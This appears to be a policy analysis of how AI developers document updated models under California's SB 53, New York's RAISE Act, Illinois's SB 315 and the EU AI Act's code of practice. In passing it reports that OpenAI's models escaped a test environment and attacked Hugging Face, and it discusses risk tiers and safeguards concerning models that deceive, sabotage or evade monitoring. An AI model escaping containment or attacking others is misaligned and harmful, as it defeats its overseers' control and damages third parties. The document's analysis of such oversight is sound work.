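When testers detect a change, the next step is to see whether the developer announced one around that date. Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, examined how well nine companies' public documents support this kind of check:

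| Practice | Companies out of nine |
|---|---|
| Offer dated or numbered model names | 9 |
| Keep a changelog or release notes | 8 |
| Publish numerical safety results | 7 |
| Have terms of service that permit outside benchmarking | 3 |
| List which snapshot each alias points to | 2 |
| Mark safety-relevant changes in release notes | 2 |
| Name the exact snapshot they tested for safety | 1 |
| Let outsiders confirm that the served model is the tested one | 0 |

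Anthropic, in the second-to-last row, gets only partial credit. It states in the Opus 4.7 card that it tested the final released snapshot, but some of the figures it reports for dangerous capabilities are the highest scores from several internal versions. None of the seven companies with a comparable chatbot tells users which dated snapshot the chatbot is running.

OpenAI scored highest overall, with 23 of 37 points, and Meta scored lowest, with eight. One person scored the companies and a co-author then checked the evidence, so small differences between companies mean little. The zero in the last row is more reliable because the researchers searched specifically for counterexamples. They cite Replicate, a company that hosts models, as evidence that providers could do better. Replicate labels each version with a digital fingerprint and keeps old versions available, so a tester can return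 to the same one later.

Three of the nine companies permit outside benchmarking. The other six either restrict it outright or ban using the service to build competing products, a rule they could apply to benchmarking. Abraham and Bucknall propose a legal exemption for good-faith testing. They also want changes in measured behaviour to trigger disclosure, even if the developer considers the update minor.

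The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores major developers on a much wider range of disclosures, had a similar result. According to Abraham and Bucknall, its 2025 report identified disclosure after deployment as one of the industry's weakest areas.

Retirements can also interrupt outside testing. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026), which examines audits of whether models treat groups of people fairly, finds that providers give dates for changes to their products but not for drift in the versions behind them. It also records OpenAI's announcement on October 14, 2026, that it would shut down a dated GPT-4.1 snapshot on January 14, 2027. That is three months' notice, half of what OpenAI's policy promises for a generally available model. A researcher who repeats an audit once a year could find that the model is no longer available.

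Other services check for changes in the documents that developers publish. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, runs Watchtower, which tracks changes to AI companies' published policies. ConductAtlas compares successive versions of OpenAI's system cards. Such comparisons can show exactly which words changed, even when the company discloses only the subject of a revision, as OpenAI did for the GPT-5.5 card in April 2026.

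These services find edits easily, but readers still have to judge whether an edit matters. Many of the changes ConductAtlas has logged in OpenAI's cards were only altered links. Filtering out link changes would save readers time, but it could hide that a developer had pointed an old link at a different safety report.

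## California's SB 53 and the laws of New York and Illinois

Before 2026, American developers mostly decided for themselves whether to document an updated model. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect at the start of that year. It requires developers to publish a report when they deploy a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version" of an existing one. The statute doesn't define that phrase, so developers still have a lot of say over which updates need a report.

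### Who has to report

The enacted text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer.

Small updates can therefore bring a model under the law. Suppose a developer trains a model with 9.2 × 10^25 operations and uses another 0.3 × 10^25 for each update. The third update takes the total to 10.1 × 10^25, which makes that version a frontier model. The developer would arguably have to report on it as a new frontier model, even if the update only changed the model's tone. A company that fine-tunes someone else's model appears to be exempt unless it uses, or plans to use, that much computing power itself.

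All frontier developers must publish a basic report. A "large" frontier developer, one that together with its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, must also include information about catastrophic risk. It must publish and follow a framework that explains how it assesses and manages such risks.

According to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*, only a handful of models exceeded 10^26 operations in mid-2026, but analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Outsiders often can't tell whether a model is covered, because developers seldom publish their training compute.

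SB 53 defines a frontier model by its training compute, so a model can be less capable than its developer's other models and still need a report. This removes an excuse OpenAI used in 2025, when it released GPT-4.1 without a system card on the grounds that it was "not a frontier model".

The statute also has no exception for releases labelled "experimental" or "preview". A developer deploys a model by making it available to a third party for use, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. Google called Gemini 2.5 Pro experimental when it delayed that model's card. Today it might argue that it had released such a model for evaluation, but that argument would be hard to sustain for a free product open to everyone.

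### What the report must contain

A developer can put the required information in a system card. OpenAI's August 2026 document on GPT-5.6 is a useful example, because a footnote on its third page covers several items on the statutory list in a few lines:

| Required information | Who must give it | Where it appears in the August document |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's website | All frontier developers | Footnote |
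| A way for people to contact the developer | All | Footnote: support chat |
| Release date | All | Front page: August 6, 2026 |
| Supported languages | All | Footnote: link to a list for ChatGPT |
| Types of output, such as text or images | All | Not in the footnote |
| Intended uses | All | Footnote: use in line with OpenAI's policies |
| Restrictions on use | All | Footnote: usage policies and terms |
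| Summary of catastrophic risk assessments | Large developers | Chapter on the Preparedness Framework |
| Results of those assessments | Large | Same chapter |
| Extent of outside evaluators' involvement | Large | No section of its own |
| Other steps taken under the developer's framework | Large | Section on safeguards |

Some of these entries give little detail. The link for supported languages leads to a help page about changing ChatGPT's language setting, which may list the languages of the menus instead of those the model writes well. OpenAI also writes in the footnote that it intends people to use GPT-5.6 in accordance with its policies, but doesn't explain what the model is for. The law sets no minimum level of detail, so these entries may be enough to comply.

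Its definition of risk is also narrow. A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with weapons such as biological ones, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evading control. Under this definition, OpenAI didn't have to report the decline in GPT-5.6 Sol's self-harm score in August. The flattering GPT-4o update of 2025 would probably have fallen outside the risk provisions too.

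SB 53 is strictest about timing, requiring developers to publish the report before they release the model or at the same time. If the law had applied in 2025, and if Gemini 2.5 Pro was large enough to be covered, Google couldn't have waited almost five weeks to publish its severe-risk results. But the law doesn't require developers to describe what changed, name the snapshot they tested, compare the new version with the old one, keep earlier reports online or announce that an existing model name now points to different weights. If Google redirects customers from one documented model to another, that doesn't count as deploying a new model.

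Developers may redact information to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns permit, and keep the unredacted information for five years.

A large developer faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation if it fails to publish a compliant report, breaks its own framework or makes a prohibited misleading statement about risk. The penalty doesn't apply to smaller frontier developers, and only the state's Attorney General can sue for it. The maximum penalty for one violation is less than 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company it can apply to. The statute doesn't specify whether a missing report counts as one violation or as a new one each day.

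Legislators weakened the bill to meet opponents' concerns. They cut the maximum penalty from $10 million and dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, according to *SB 53*, a September 2025 analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The committee described the remaining bill as "very light-touch".

### Who decides what is "substantially modified"

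Large developers must explain in their frameworks how they decide when they have modified a model enough to need a report, so the legislature left the threshold to the companies. Smaller frontier developers must also report on modified models, but they don't need a framework and so don't have to publish a threshold.

SB 53 doesn't direct a state agency to define "substantially modified". Earlier drafts would have let the Attorney General adjust by regulation which developers the law covers. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that the final version instead has the Department of Technology recommend changes to the legislature. The department's first recommendations, due by January 1, 2027, concern the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", but not "substantially modified". If the Attorney General and a company disagree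 about that phrase, a court may have to interpret it with little guidance.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, which the company designates as its framework under SB 53, contains no test for the phrase. The closest rule applies to models covered by EU law. OpenAI will update its report on such a model if something has "materially undermined" its reasons for accepting the risks, for instance if further training has materially changed the model's capabilities. OpenAI also says it may run lighter tests when it releases an updated model, to decide whether the report needs an update.

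A lawyer for OpenAI could argue that these passages together give the explanation California requires, since OpenAI treats the European and Californian reports as the same document. But the first rule expressly covers only models subject to the EU AI Act, and the passage on lighter tests doesn't say what result would make a modification substantial.

Anthropic used the same phrase when it announced its SB 53 framework, recommending that developers update their system cards if they substantially modify a model. A company can write a measurable rule, as Anthropic had already done with the fourfold threshold in its 2025 policy.

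There is a reasonable argument for leaving the phrase open. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison of the three state laws by the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point because AI changes faster than prescriptive rules can track. A numerical threshold chosen in 2025 might already be useless. But a company that sets its own threshold has an interest in setting a high one. If it doesn't publish the threshold, readers who find no report on an update can't tell whether the change was small or the threshold was high.

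The statute also doesn't specify which earlier version to compare an update with. If a developer compares each update only with the one before, a model can improve greatly in small steps without ever needing a new report. A sensible framework would compare each version with the last one that had a report, as Anthropic's policy did in 2025.

### Three invented updates

If a developer retrains its model to sound warmer and the model's scores on biology and hacking tests stay the same, the argument against requiring a new report is stronger than the argument for one. "Substantially" has to exclude some modifications, and a friendlier tone is unlikely to affect catastrophic risk. If every change of style counted, a developer that made one each month would publish 12 nearly identical reports a year. The argument for a new report is that any retraining can have side effects, as OpenAI learned when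 a change to the length of o4-mini's answers led to more content flags. A developer can only know that the dangerous capabilities are unchanged if it tests them, but SB 53 doesn't clearly require it to run those tests before deciding that it doesn't have to publish a report.

By contrast, further training that makes a model much better at hacking is very likely a substantial modification. Suppose a model keeps its name but goes from completing 20% of simulated attacks on computer networks to completing 60%. Unsupervised cyberattacks are one of the catastrophic risks in the statute, and its rule for counting compute treats fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as material modifications. The report also has to summarise the results as well as the developer's overall judgment, so the published result would be badly out of date even if both versions belonged in the same risk tier and had the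 same safeguards.

The hardest changes to classify are those that alter a model's safeguards but not its weights. Suppose a developer removes a classifier that blocked questions about dangerous viruses. The wording of SB 53 favours the developer, because the law identifies a frontier model by how much computing power was used to train it. On that reading, removing the classifier does not create a new model, because the weights are the same.

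Some of the statute's text supports the broad reading. It defines an AI model as an "engineered or machine-based system", which could include the classifiers around the weights. Large developers also have to summarise the other steps they have taken under their frameworks, which presumably include safeguards. A public report that describes a classifier the company has removed would mislead readers about the risk. The narrow reading is probably closer to the law's wording, though the broad one better serves its purpose.

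Other duties in SB 53 may cover the most serious cases. If the developer's framework requires the classifier, removing it violates the framework whether or not a new report is due. SB 53 also prohibits the developer from making materially misleading statements about how it manages catastrophic risk, though it is unclear whether leaving an old system card online counts as making one.

Anthropic changed Claude Fable 5's classifiers in July and August 2026, first tightening the rules on hacking and then loosening those on biology. If "model" means only the weights, neither change required a new report. That reading would also let OpenAI rely on the GPT-5.4 Thinking card for GPT-5.4 Pro, which probably used the same weights with more computation, even if the extra computation made Pro better at something dangerous.

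### What OpenAI's August document suggests

OpenAI may have treated the August versions of GPT-5.6 as new or substantially modified. It published a system card for them on the day of release, and the footnote follows the statutory list closely enough to suggest that OpenAI wrote it with SB 53 in mind. But OpenAI doesn't mention the law in the footnote and refers only to GPT-5.6 in general, so it could have reused standard wording or published the card as a precaution.

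The June 2026 update to GPT-5.5 Instant, whose safety scores appeared in the August document, suggests that OpenAI's threshold excludes some retraining. If OpenAI published no separate report in June, it presumably thought the modification wasn't substantial or the model was below the compute threshold. The known changes mostly concerned self-harm and sexual content, which would support the explanation that OpenAI didn't consider the modification substantial.

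### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public dispute under SB 53 came five weeks after the law took effect and concerned safeguards rather than a missing report. In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it had rated "High" for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, then accused OpenAI of breaking that framework (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). The group said the framework required special safeguards at that level to prevent the model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities, and that OpenAI didn't appear to have them in place.

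OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework. In the system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, it said that the safeguards were necessary only when high hacking ability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It had found no such autonomy in the model. OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that it had no definitive test for long-range autonomy, only indirect tests and its experts' judgment.

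Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that sponsored the bill, said the wording didn't look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project added that OpenAI couldn't rule out the autonomy, because an older, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks alone. It also argued that OpenAI should have cleared up any ambiguity before the release.

That last point is persuasive even if OpenAI's interpretation is right. A company that materially changes its framework must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. If it can instead resolve an ambiguity in its own favour in the system card of the model at issue, outsiders can't easily tell whether it has clarified the framework or changed it.

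### The missing risk tiers

The Midas Project's second complaint, in September, concerned the *Frontier Governance Framework*. OpenAI sets out risk tiers there that don't appear in its earlier Preparedness Framework. In shortened form:

| Risk | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | Helps with known methods of attack | Removes bottlenecks, for instance by automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help |
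| Biological and chemical weapons | Gives little advantage over public information, or minor help to experts | Helps novices create known threats | Helps experts create highly dangerous new threats |
| Loss of control | Deceives people only in narrow, heavily prompted situations | Reliably evades many kinds of detection | Monitoring can't reliably rule out that it is evading control |

A fourth category, harmful manipulation, has no numbered tiers. OpenAI calls both its approach to that risk and most of the loss-of-control tiers exploratory.

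*OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reported that OpenAI hadn't assigned these tiers to the GPT-5.6 preview, the full release or GPT-6 Astra. The Midas Project alleged that the company had broken SB 53 at least three times during the year. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, said companies could choose their own rules but had to follow them. Forlini and a co-author found the missing assessment of loss of control striking because OpenAI's models had escaped a test environment in July and attacked the AI company Hugging Face.

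OpenAI again said it was "confident" that it complied. It called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach and said the newer document explained how its practices align with particular regulations. On this view, the company had done the required assessment and reported it in different terms.

That works fairly well for hacking and biology. OpenAI rated Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, and Forlini describes that level in terms much like those of Tier 3. The article goes too far in claiming that no section of the cards corresponds to any of the four risks, since OpenAI's cards have sections on hacking and on biological and chemical risks.

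The defence is weaker on loss of control. The Midas Project says the Preparedness Framework has no assessment of it. OpenAI does assess whether its models can speed up AI research, which overlaps with loss of control, and its July card for GPT-5.6 included tests of how the model behaved as a coding agent. But neither shows whether a model can reliably evade monitoring, which separates Tier 2 from Tier 1.

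OpenAI could also argue, though its published replies don't, that its framework promises to estimate risks with tiers only "where appropriate and practicable" and doesn't expressly promise to publish a tier number for each model. But the statute requires a large developer to summarise the assessments it carried out under its framework and their results. Any tiers OpenAI assigned therefore look like results it should have published. If it assigned none, it would have to explain why doing so was inappropriate or impracticable for three major releases.

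The two complaints also suggest that companies can choose under SB 53 whether to separate their legal commitments from their broader safety promises. In February, both sides argued over the Preparedness Framework. Since May, OpenAI has had a separate document "designed to meet the baseline legal requirements", while the Preparedness Framework may go beyond them. OpenAI could now argue that promises it makes only in the older framework aren't enforceable under California law. It hasn't made this argument in its public replies to the complaints, and a court might disagree, partly because OpenAI writes that the two documents "together" describe its practices.

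### What the Attorney General has done

When Nolan asked about the February complaint, the Attorney General's office said it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but couldn't confirm or deny an investigation. The office's later public action against OpenAI has been about the attack on Hugging Face.

At the end of September, Attorney General Rob Bonta served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena as part of a formal investigation into the attack and other security incidents. In its announcement, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), his office said it was also monitoring the industry's compliance with California laws. It said it was ready to enforce new laws on companion chatbots and chatbot-enabled toys once they took effect, but it didn't name SB 53. OpenAI told CBS News, in *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over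 incidents involving its AI models*, that it had strengthened its safeguards and looked forward to providing the information.

California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on November 16. In *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), his office accused the company of misleading and endangering the public by developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), the state alleges a public nuisance and unfair or fraudulent business practices. A court could decide those claims without considering what makes a model substantially modified or whether OpenAI should have published its risk tiers.

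OpenAI itself had called for a stronger SB 53 in August. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* quotes its proposals, which include monitoring models during training and testing for serious incidents and preventing them from getting around internal security controls. These respond to the Hugging Face attack and wouldn't tell anyone when an update needs a report. (The article also says that OpenAI opposed the bill in 2024. SB 53 didn't exist until January 2025, so this must refer to SB 1047, a broader bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed.)

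*Trust but Verify* (2026), by Ziosi and 12 co-authors for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains what California is attempting with SB 53. The state trusts companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, and public bodies then check their claims. The lead writer is Scott Singer. One author has since moved to Anthropic, another to the California office that receives incident reports, and an adviser to OpenAI. All three organizations have a stake in the outcome.

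The Carnegie report treats the level of detail in frameworks as one of the main choices still open to California. For updated models, a detailed framework would specify which test results make a modification substantial, and an official could compare them with the company's own scores. With a vague framework, the official can establish that a company released an update without a report, but cannot easily establish that the company broke its own rule. Ziosi and her co-authors also say that California needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation, which would help when the company's scores are in doubt.

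### New York and Illinois

New York enacted the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*, a legal summary that Mondaq published in April 2026. Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on July 6, 2026. Like California's SB 53, both laws apply to out-of-state developers whose models are available in the state, according to Mondaq.

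| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enacted | September 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
| Compute threshold | 10^26 operations | 10^26 operations | 10^26 operations |
| Safety framework | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Transparency reports | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Incident reporting | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Annual independent audit | No | No | Yes, for large developers |

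California's law was a model for Illinois's, so the two states probably treat modified models similarly. Small differences in wording could still matter, because a developer that wants to publish one report for all three states would have to satisfy whichever law has the lowest threshold for an update. The GW Regulatory Studies Center expects many frontier developers to follow the strictest common standard, which could make these laws work like a national one.

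The biggest difference is that Illinois provides for outside audits, which California gave up. An auditor could examine updates for which the developer published nothing and ask why. However, if the developer's framework doesn't explain what makes a modification substantial, the auditor can criticise the omission but can't show that a particular update was substantial.

Annual audits are also slow compared with the pace of releases. OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 Instant in May 2026, updated it in May and June, and replaced it in ChatGPT in August. An audit the following spring would examine decisions about versions that most customers could no longer use. It could still improve the company's later decisions, but it wouldn't help the people who had used those versions.

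OpenAI endorsed SB 315 and released its *Frontier Governance Framework* on the day the bill passed the Illinois House. California requires large developers to have a framework and can fine them for breaking it, so Mondaq's description of the document as voluntary is misleading there.

### Whether federal law has displaced these duties

SB 53 doesn't apply where federal law preempts it or where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency. In 2025 President Trump signed an executive order aimed at blocking state AI safety laws, according to CBS News. Such an order can direct federal agencies to challenge state laws but can't repeal them. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes both active federal opposition and an emerging consensus among states on published safety frameworks.

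The duties appear to remain in force. In October 2026, AEI described all three laws as enacted, and the Carnegie report of November 10 still gave advice on implementing SB 53. Bonta's office says it has opposed three federal attempts to prevent state regulation of AI and will keep defending California's laws. A court ruling or an act of Congress could still change that.

In September 2026, Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord that commits the companies to internal controls. SB 53 lets California accept compliance with an equivalent federal standard only for incident reports, so a developer that followed the accord in full would still have to produce a transparency report for its next substantially modified model.

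## The EU AI Act: keeping documentation current for a modified model

Under the EU AI Act, a model that its developer trains further usually counts as the same model, and the developer must keep its documentation up to date. Most of that documentation goes to a regulator or to business customers, so a developer can comply fully while the public learns little about an update. In California, by contrast, a developer has to decide whether an update changes a model enough to need a new public report.

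### Who receives each document

The AI Act places these duties on providers, the companies that put a general-purpose AI model on the EU market under their own name, wherever they are based. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) generally count a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 computing operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. Above 10^25 operations, the Act presumes a model carries systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm specific to the most advanced models. That threshold is a tenth of California's, so it covers more models.

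Article 53 applies to all these providers and deals mostly with documentation. Article 55 applies only to providers of models with systemic risk, who must test the models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack. A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives developers a detailed way to comply with both articles and adds the Model Report.

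| Document | Where the duty comes from | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation, including training, testing and results | Article 53 | The Commission's AI Office and national authorities, on request |
| Information for businesses that build on the model | Article 53 | Those businesses |
| Copyright policy | Article 53 | Nobody by default; the code encourages a public summary |
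| Summary of the training content | Article 53 | The public |
| Reports of serious incidents | Article 55 | The AI Office and, in some cases, national authorities |
| Model Report | Code of Practice, to meet Article 55 | The AI Office |
| Shortened Model Report | Code of Practice | The public, but only under certain conditions |

The training summary is the only one of these documents that every provider has to publish. It describes the model's training data, so it wouldn't show that an update had made the model easier to jailbreak or worse at handling conversations about self-harm.

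Developers that release a model under a free and open-source licence don't have to prepare the first two documents unless the model has systemic risk. Releasing open weights would therefore not exempt DeepSeek for a model trained with more than 10^25 operations. Calling a release experimental is also unlikely to exempt a developer, because the Act covers models that a company supplies commercially, even free of charge. The Commission's examples of putting a model on the market include offering it through a chatbot, a mobile app or an API. The free release of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 would fit that description.

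### When an update counts as the same model

According to the European Commission, a model's lifecycle begins with its large pre-training run, in which it learns its general abilities from a huge body of data. Anything the provider does to the model afterward, whether before or after release, is part of the same lifecycle. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), a law firm's summary, states that such changes "never" create a new model.

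Clifford Chance's *GPAI Guidelines Insights* (2025) notes that the Commission's earlier working documents treated a model modified by its own provider as a distinct model if the changes used more than a third of the original training compute. The Commission appears to have dropped this rule for original providers and kept it for other companies.

Under the final rule, whether releases count as the same model depends on their pre-training run, not their version names. The three versions of GPT-5.5 Instant from May and June 2026 are presumably one model, and so are DeepSeek's R1 and R1-0528 if they share a pre-training run. A developer could also give the same model a new number or reuse a familiar name for a new model. Outsiders often can't tell whether a release is a new model, because developers seldom disclose which pre-training run it came from.

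This approach avoids one weakness of California's. A developer can't avoid documentation by making many small changes, since all of them belong in the same file. But a model can improve enormously after release without becoming a new model, so documentation of those improvements depends entirely on the rules for updating the file.

Whether an update counts as a new model also affects when the provider must comply. Articles 53 and 55 have applied since August 2, 2025, but providers have until August 2, 2027, to bring models that were already on the market into compliance. The European Commission says this later date covers such models "throughout their entire lifecycle". Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 and Opus 4.1 a few days after the duties began. If the two share a pre-training run, Opus 4.1 counts as a model already on the market, and Anthropic has until August 2027 to bring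 it into compliance. The same deadline would apply to a 2026 update of any model from before the cut-off.

The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act. But the Commission has said it will base its enforcement on them, so a developer that relies on a different reading takes a risk.

### When another company becomes the provider

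Many companies adapt models that someone else developed. Such a company becomes the provider of the modified model only if it has significantly changed the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rough test, the Commission asks whether the company used more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original. For a model trained with 10^26 operations, the threshold is:

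10^26 ÷ 3 ≈ 3.3 × 10^25 operations

A company that uses 2 × 10^25 operations to adapt this model stays below the threshold, even though that is twice the level at which the Act presumes systemic risk in a model trained from scratch. A company that uses 4 × 10^25 operations exceeds the threshold. The company must count the computing power used for training and for generating private training data, but not for testing. The European Commission acknowledges that few modifications may currently meet the threshold and says the threshold is mainly meant for the future.

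The threshold is much lower if the company doesn't know the original model's training compute and can't estimate it. For a model with systemic risk, the company then uses a third of 10^25 operations, or about 3.3 × 10^24. Someone who uses 10^25 operations to adapt our example model is therefore a provider if the original figure is secret and impossible to estimate, but not if it is known. Developers that keep their training compute secret could leave their customers with duties they would otherwise avoid.

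Compute estimates only have to be accurate to within 30%. If a company estimates the original model's training compute at 10^26 FLOP and the true figure is between 0.7 and 1.3 times that, the correct threshold could be anywhere from 2.3 × 10^25 to 4.3 × 10^25 FLOP. A company near the threshold would be wise to assume it has crossed it.

A company that becomes a provider in this way has to prepare the Article 53 documents only for its own modification. But if the original model has systemic risk, the company takes on all the Article 55 duties for the modified model and must notify the Commission within two weeks.

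Computing power is a poor measure of some important changes. A company that downloads an open-weight model and trains it to stop refusing dangerous requests might make the model far riskier while using a tiny fraction of the original compute. The Commission could still treat that company as a provider, because the one-third test is only indicative, but the company would then have no number to plan by. The guidelines justify the threshold on the grounds that the original provider can't reasonably foresee the effects of larger modifications, which implies that it should anticipate smaller ones like this. When signatories of the code assess a model's risks, they have to consider how easily someone could remove its safeguards.

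### Updating the documentation and keeping old versions

The *Transparency Chapter* of the European Commission's code requires signatories to complete the Article 53 documentation by the time they put a model on the market, and then to revise it to reflect relevant changes, "including in relation to updated versions of the same model". The chapter sets no deadline for these revisions.

The developer must also keep each earlier version of the documentation until ten years after the model first went on the market, and an update does not restart that period. If a developer released a model in September 2026 and replaced its documentation in September 2029, it would have to keep the replaced text for another seven years. This archive is private, and few developers promise to keep old system cards online that long.

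The European Commission's *Model Documentation Form*, which signatories can use for this purpose, marks who should receive each item. Businesses that build on the model should get their items without having to ask. The AI Office and national authorities get theirs only if the AI Office requests them and gives its legal basis and purpose, and it may request only what it strictly needs. So it's possible that nobody outside the developer will ever read the section on a particular update.

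According to Dastra's online copy of the *Model Documentation Form*, developers must list the names of the publicly available versions their documentation covers. The list distinguishes versions only if each has its own name. In August 2026, the name "GPT-5.6 Sol" would have applied to both the July and August versions.

Unlike release notes, the chapter gives businesses a way to get answers from the developer. A company whose software stops working after an update can ask for any further information it needs to understand the model's capabilities and limitations. The developer normally has to answer within 14 days, which is a long time for a company with a broken product, and can still protect its trade secrets.

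The chapter gives researchers, journalists and ordinary users no such right. It only encourages developers to consider publishing some or all of the documentation.

### What goes into a Model Report

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* applies only to models with systemic risk. Signatories must give the AI Office a Model Report by the time they put such a model on the market. The developer must explain in the report why it considers the model's risks acceptable and list the foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning would no longer hold.

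The report has to describe the available versions of the model and how their risks and safeguards differ. It also has to include every test result relevant to those risks, how the scores compare across versions, and at least five random examples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. The developer must also provide the system prompt and describe how it plans to develop the model over the next six months. If OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 follows these rules, the AI Office should have the comparisons between the July and August versions that the public document lacks, at least for systemic risks.

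### Events that require an update

A signatory must update the report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" its reasons for accepting the risks. The code lists five kinds of grounds. The second column illustrates them with examples from recent cases, none of which proves that an update was due.

| Grounds for an update | What might qualify |
|---|---|
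| A condition that the developer had listed in advance has come true | OpenAI accepts a model's hacking ability because the model can't work alone for long, then finds that it can |
| The model's capabilities, tendencies, or access to tools and computing power change materially | A Pro version that uses much more computation per answer |
| The way people use the model, or the products it is part of, changes materially | OpenAI builds always-on agents that run on Astra |
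| A serious incident or near miss involves the model or a similar one | OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face in July 2026 |
| New evidence shows that the risk assessment is materially inaccurate | GPT-Red finds attacks that older tests missed |

This list is broader than Anthropic's own policy, which requires a new risk analysis only when a model is significantly more capable. The code also covers changes in a model's tendencies, such as a greater readiness to deceive, and mentions extra computation. OpenAI's argument that a Pro version is just the same model with more computation would therefore not settle whether its report needs an update.

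Changes to safeguards are also easier to classify than in California, because the code treats versions with different safeguards as versions of the same model. Removing a classifier undermines the developer's case for accepting the risks if that case depended on the classifier.

Many changes that matter to users would not require an update. Every signatory has to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of many people or of powerful decision-makers. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, and the code gives public mental health as an example to consider. OpenAI might have had to report the decline in GPT-5.6 Sol's self-harm score, but only if it had identified self-harm as a systemic risk. It could argue that self-harm doesn't qualify because the risk isn't specific to the most advanced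 models, since older chatbots can also handle conversations about self-harm badly.

### The deadlines

When a developer deliberately changes a model in a way that requires an updated report, it must finish that report and a full risk assessment before releasing the change. It has five business days after approving the report internally to give it to the AI Office. If OpenAI had treated the August 6 version of GPT-5.6 as such a change and approved the report on August 5, it would have had until August 12 to submit it. By then, people could already have been using the model for six days.

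A developer can delay delivery by up to 15 business days if the AI Office considers the developer to be acting in good faith, but it must immediately send an interim report that explains why the risks are acceptable and how the model changes the wider risk landscape. If an incident or new research prompts the update instead, the developer has a "reasonable" amount of time to complete it.

Every updated report must have a version number, a date and a changelog that explains what changed and why. Developers' public changelogs don't always explain this.

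A full assessment can take longer than the time between releases. The code suggests that testers need at least 20 business days for most risks, and both intervals between the three versions of GPT-5.5 Instant were shorter than that. Signatories can reuse parts of earlier assessments that still apply, which makes frequent updates possible. But this also gives a developer releasing a new version every month a strong reason to conclude that little has changed.

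### The six-month rule and the lighter route

A signatory must send the AI Office an updated report on its most capable models at least every six months, even if nothing has undermined its reasoning. It can skip the update if the model's capabilities, tendencies, and access to tools and computing power haven't changed, if it will release a more capable model within a month, or if the model is "similarly safe or safer" compared with one it has already assessed.

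The rule will seldom affect a developer that releases flagships quickly. OpenAI released GPT-5.4 in March 2026, GPT-5.5 in April, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September, and announced GPT-6.2 in November. None of these was clearly its most capable model for six months. An older model can remain in use long after it stops being the most capable, but only the other grounds for an update then apply to it.

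The "similarly safe or safer" category is meant to avoid repeated work on models that add little risk. The developer compares the model with a reference model, separately for each risk, and has to show that:

1. it foresees no materially different way for the new model to cause harm;
2. the new model scores no higher on simple tests of general ability and of the dangerous ability in question, apart from minor increases that don't materially raise the risk; and
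3. it knows of no other difference, including in safeguards, that would materially increase the risk.

The reference model must either have gone through a full assessment that the AI Office has received or have been on the market before the code was published. In both cases, the developer must know the model well and have no reason to think its risks are unacceptable. Claude Opus 4 was released before the code, so on that criterion it could serve as the reference for Opus 4.1. Opus 4.1 did slightly better on hacking challenges, so Anthropic would have to argue that the improvement was minor.

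If a model qualifies for every risk, it is exempt from the six-month rule, and the developer doesn't have to hire independent evaluators or publish a summary. The developer still has to give the AI Office a Model Report with evidence that the model meets the three conditions. If the reference model later turns out to be unsafe, the developer has six months to find another reference model or carry out the assessments it skipped.

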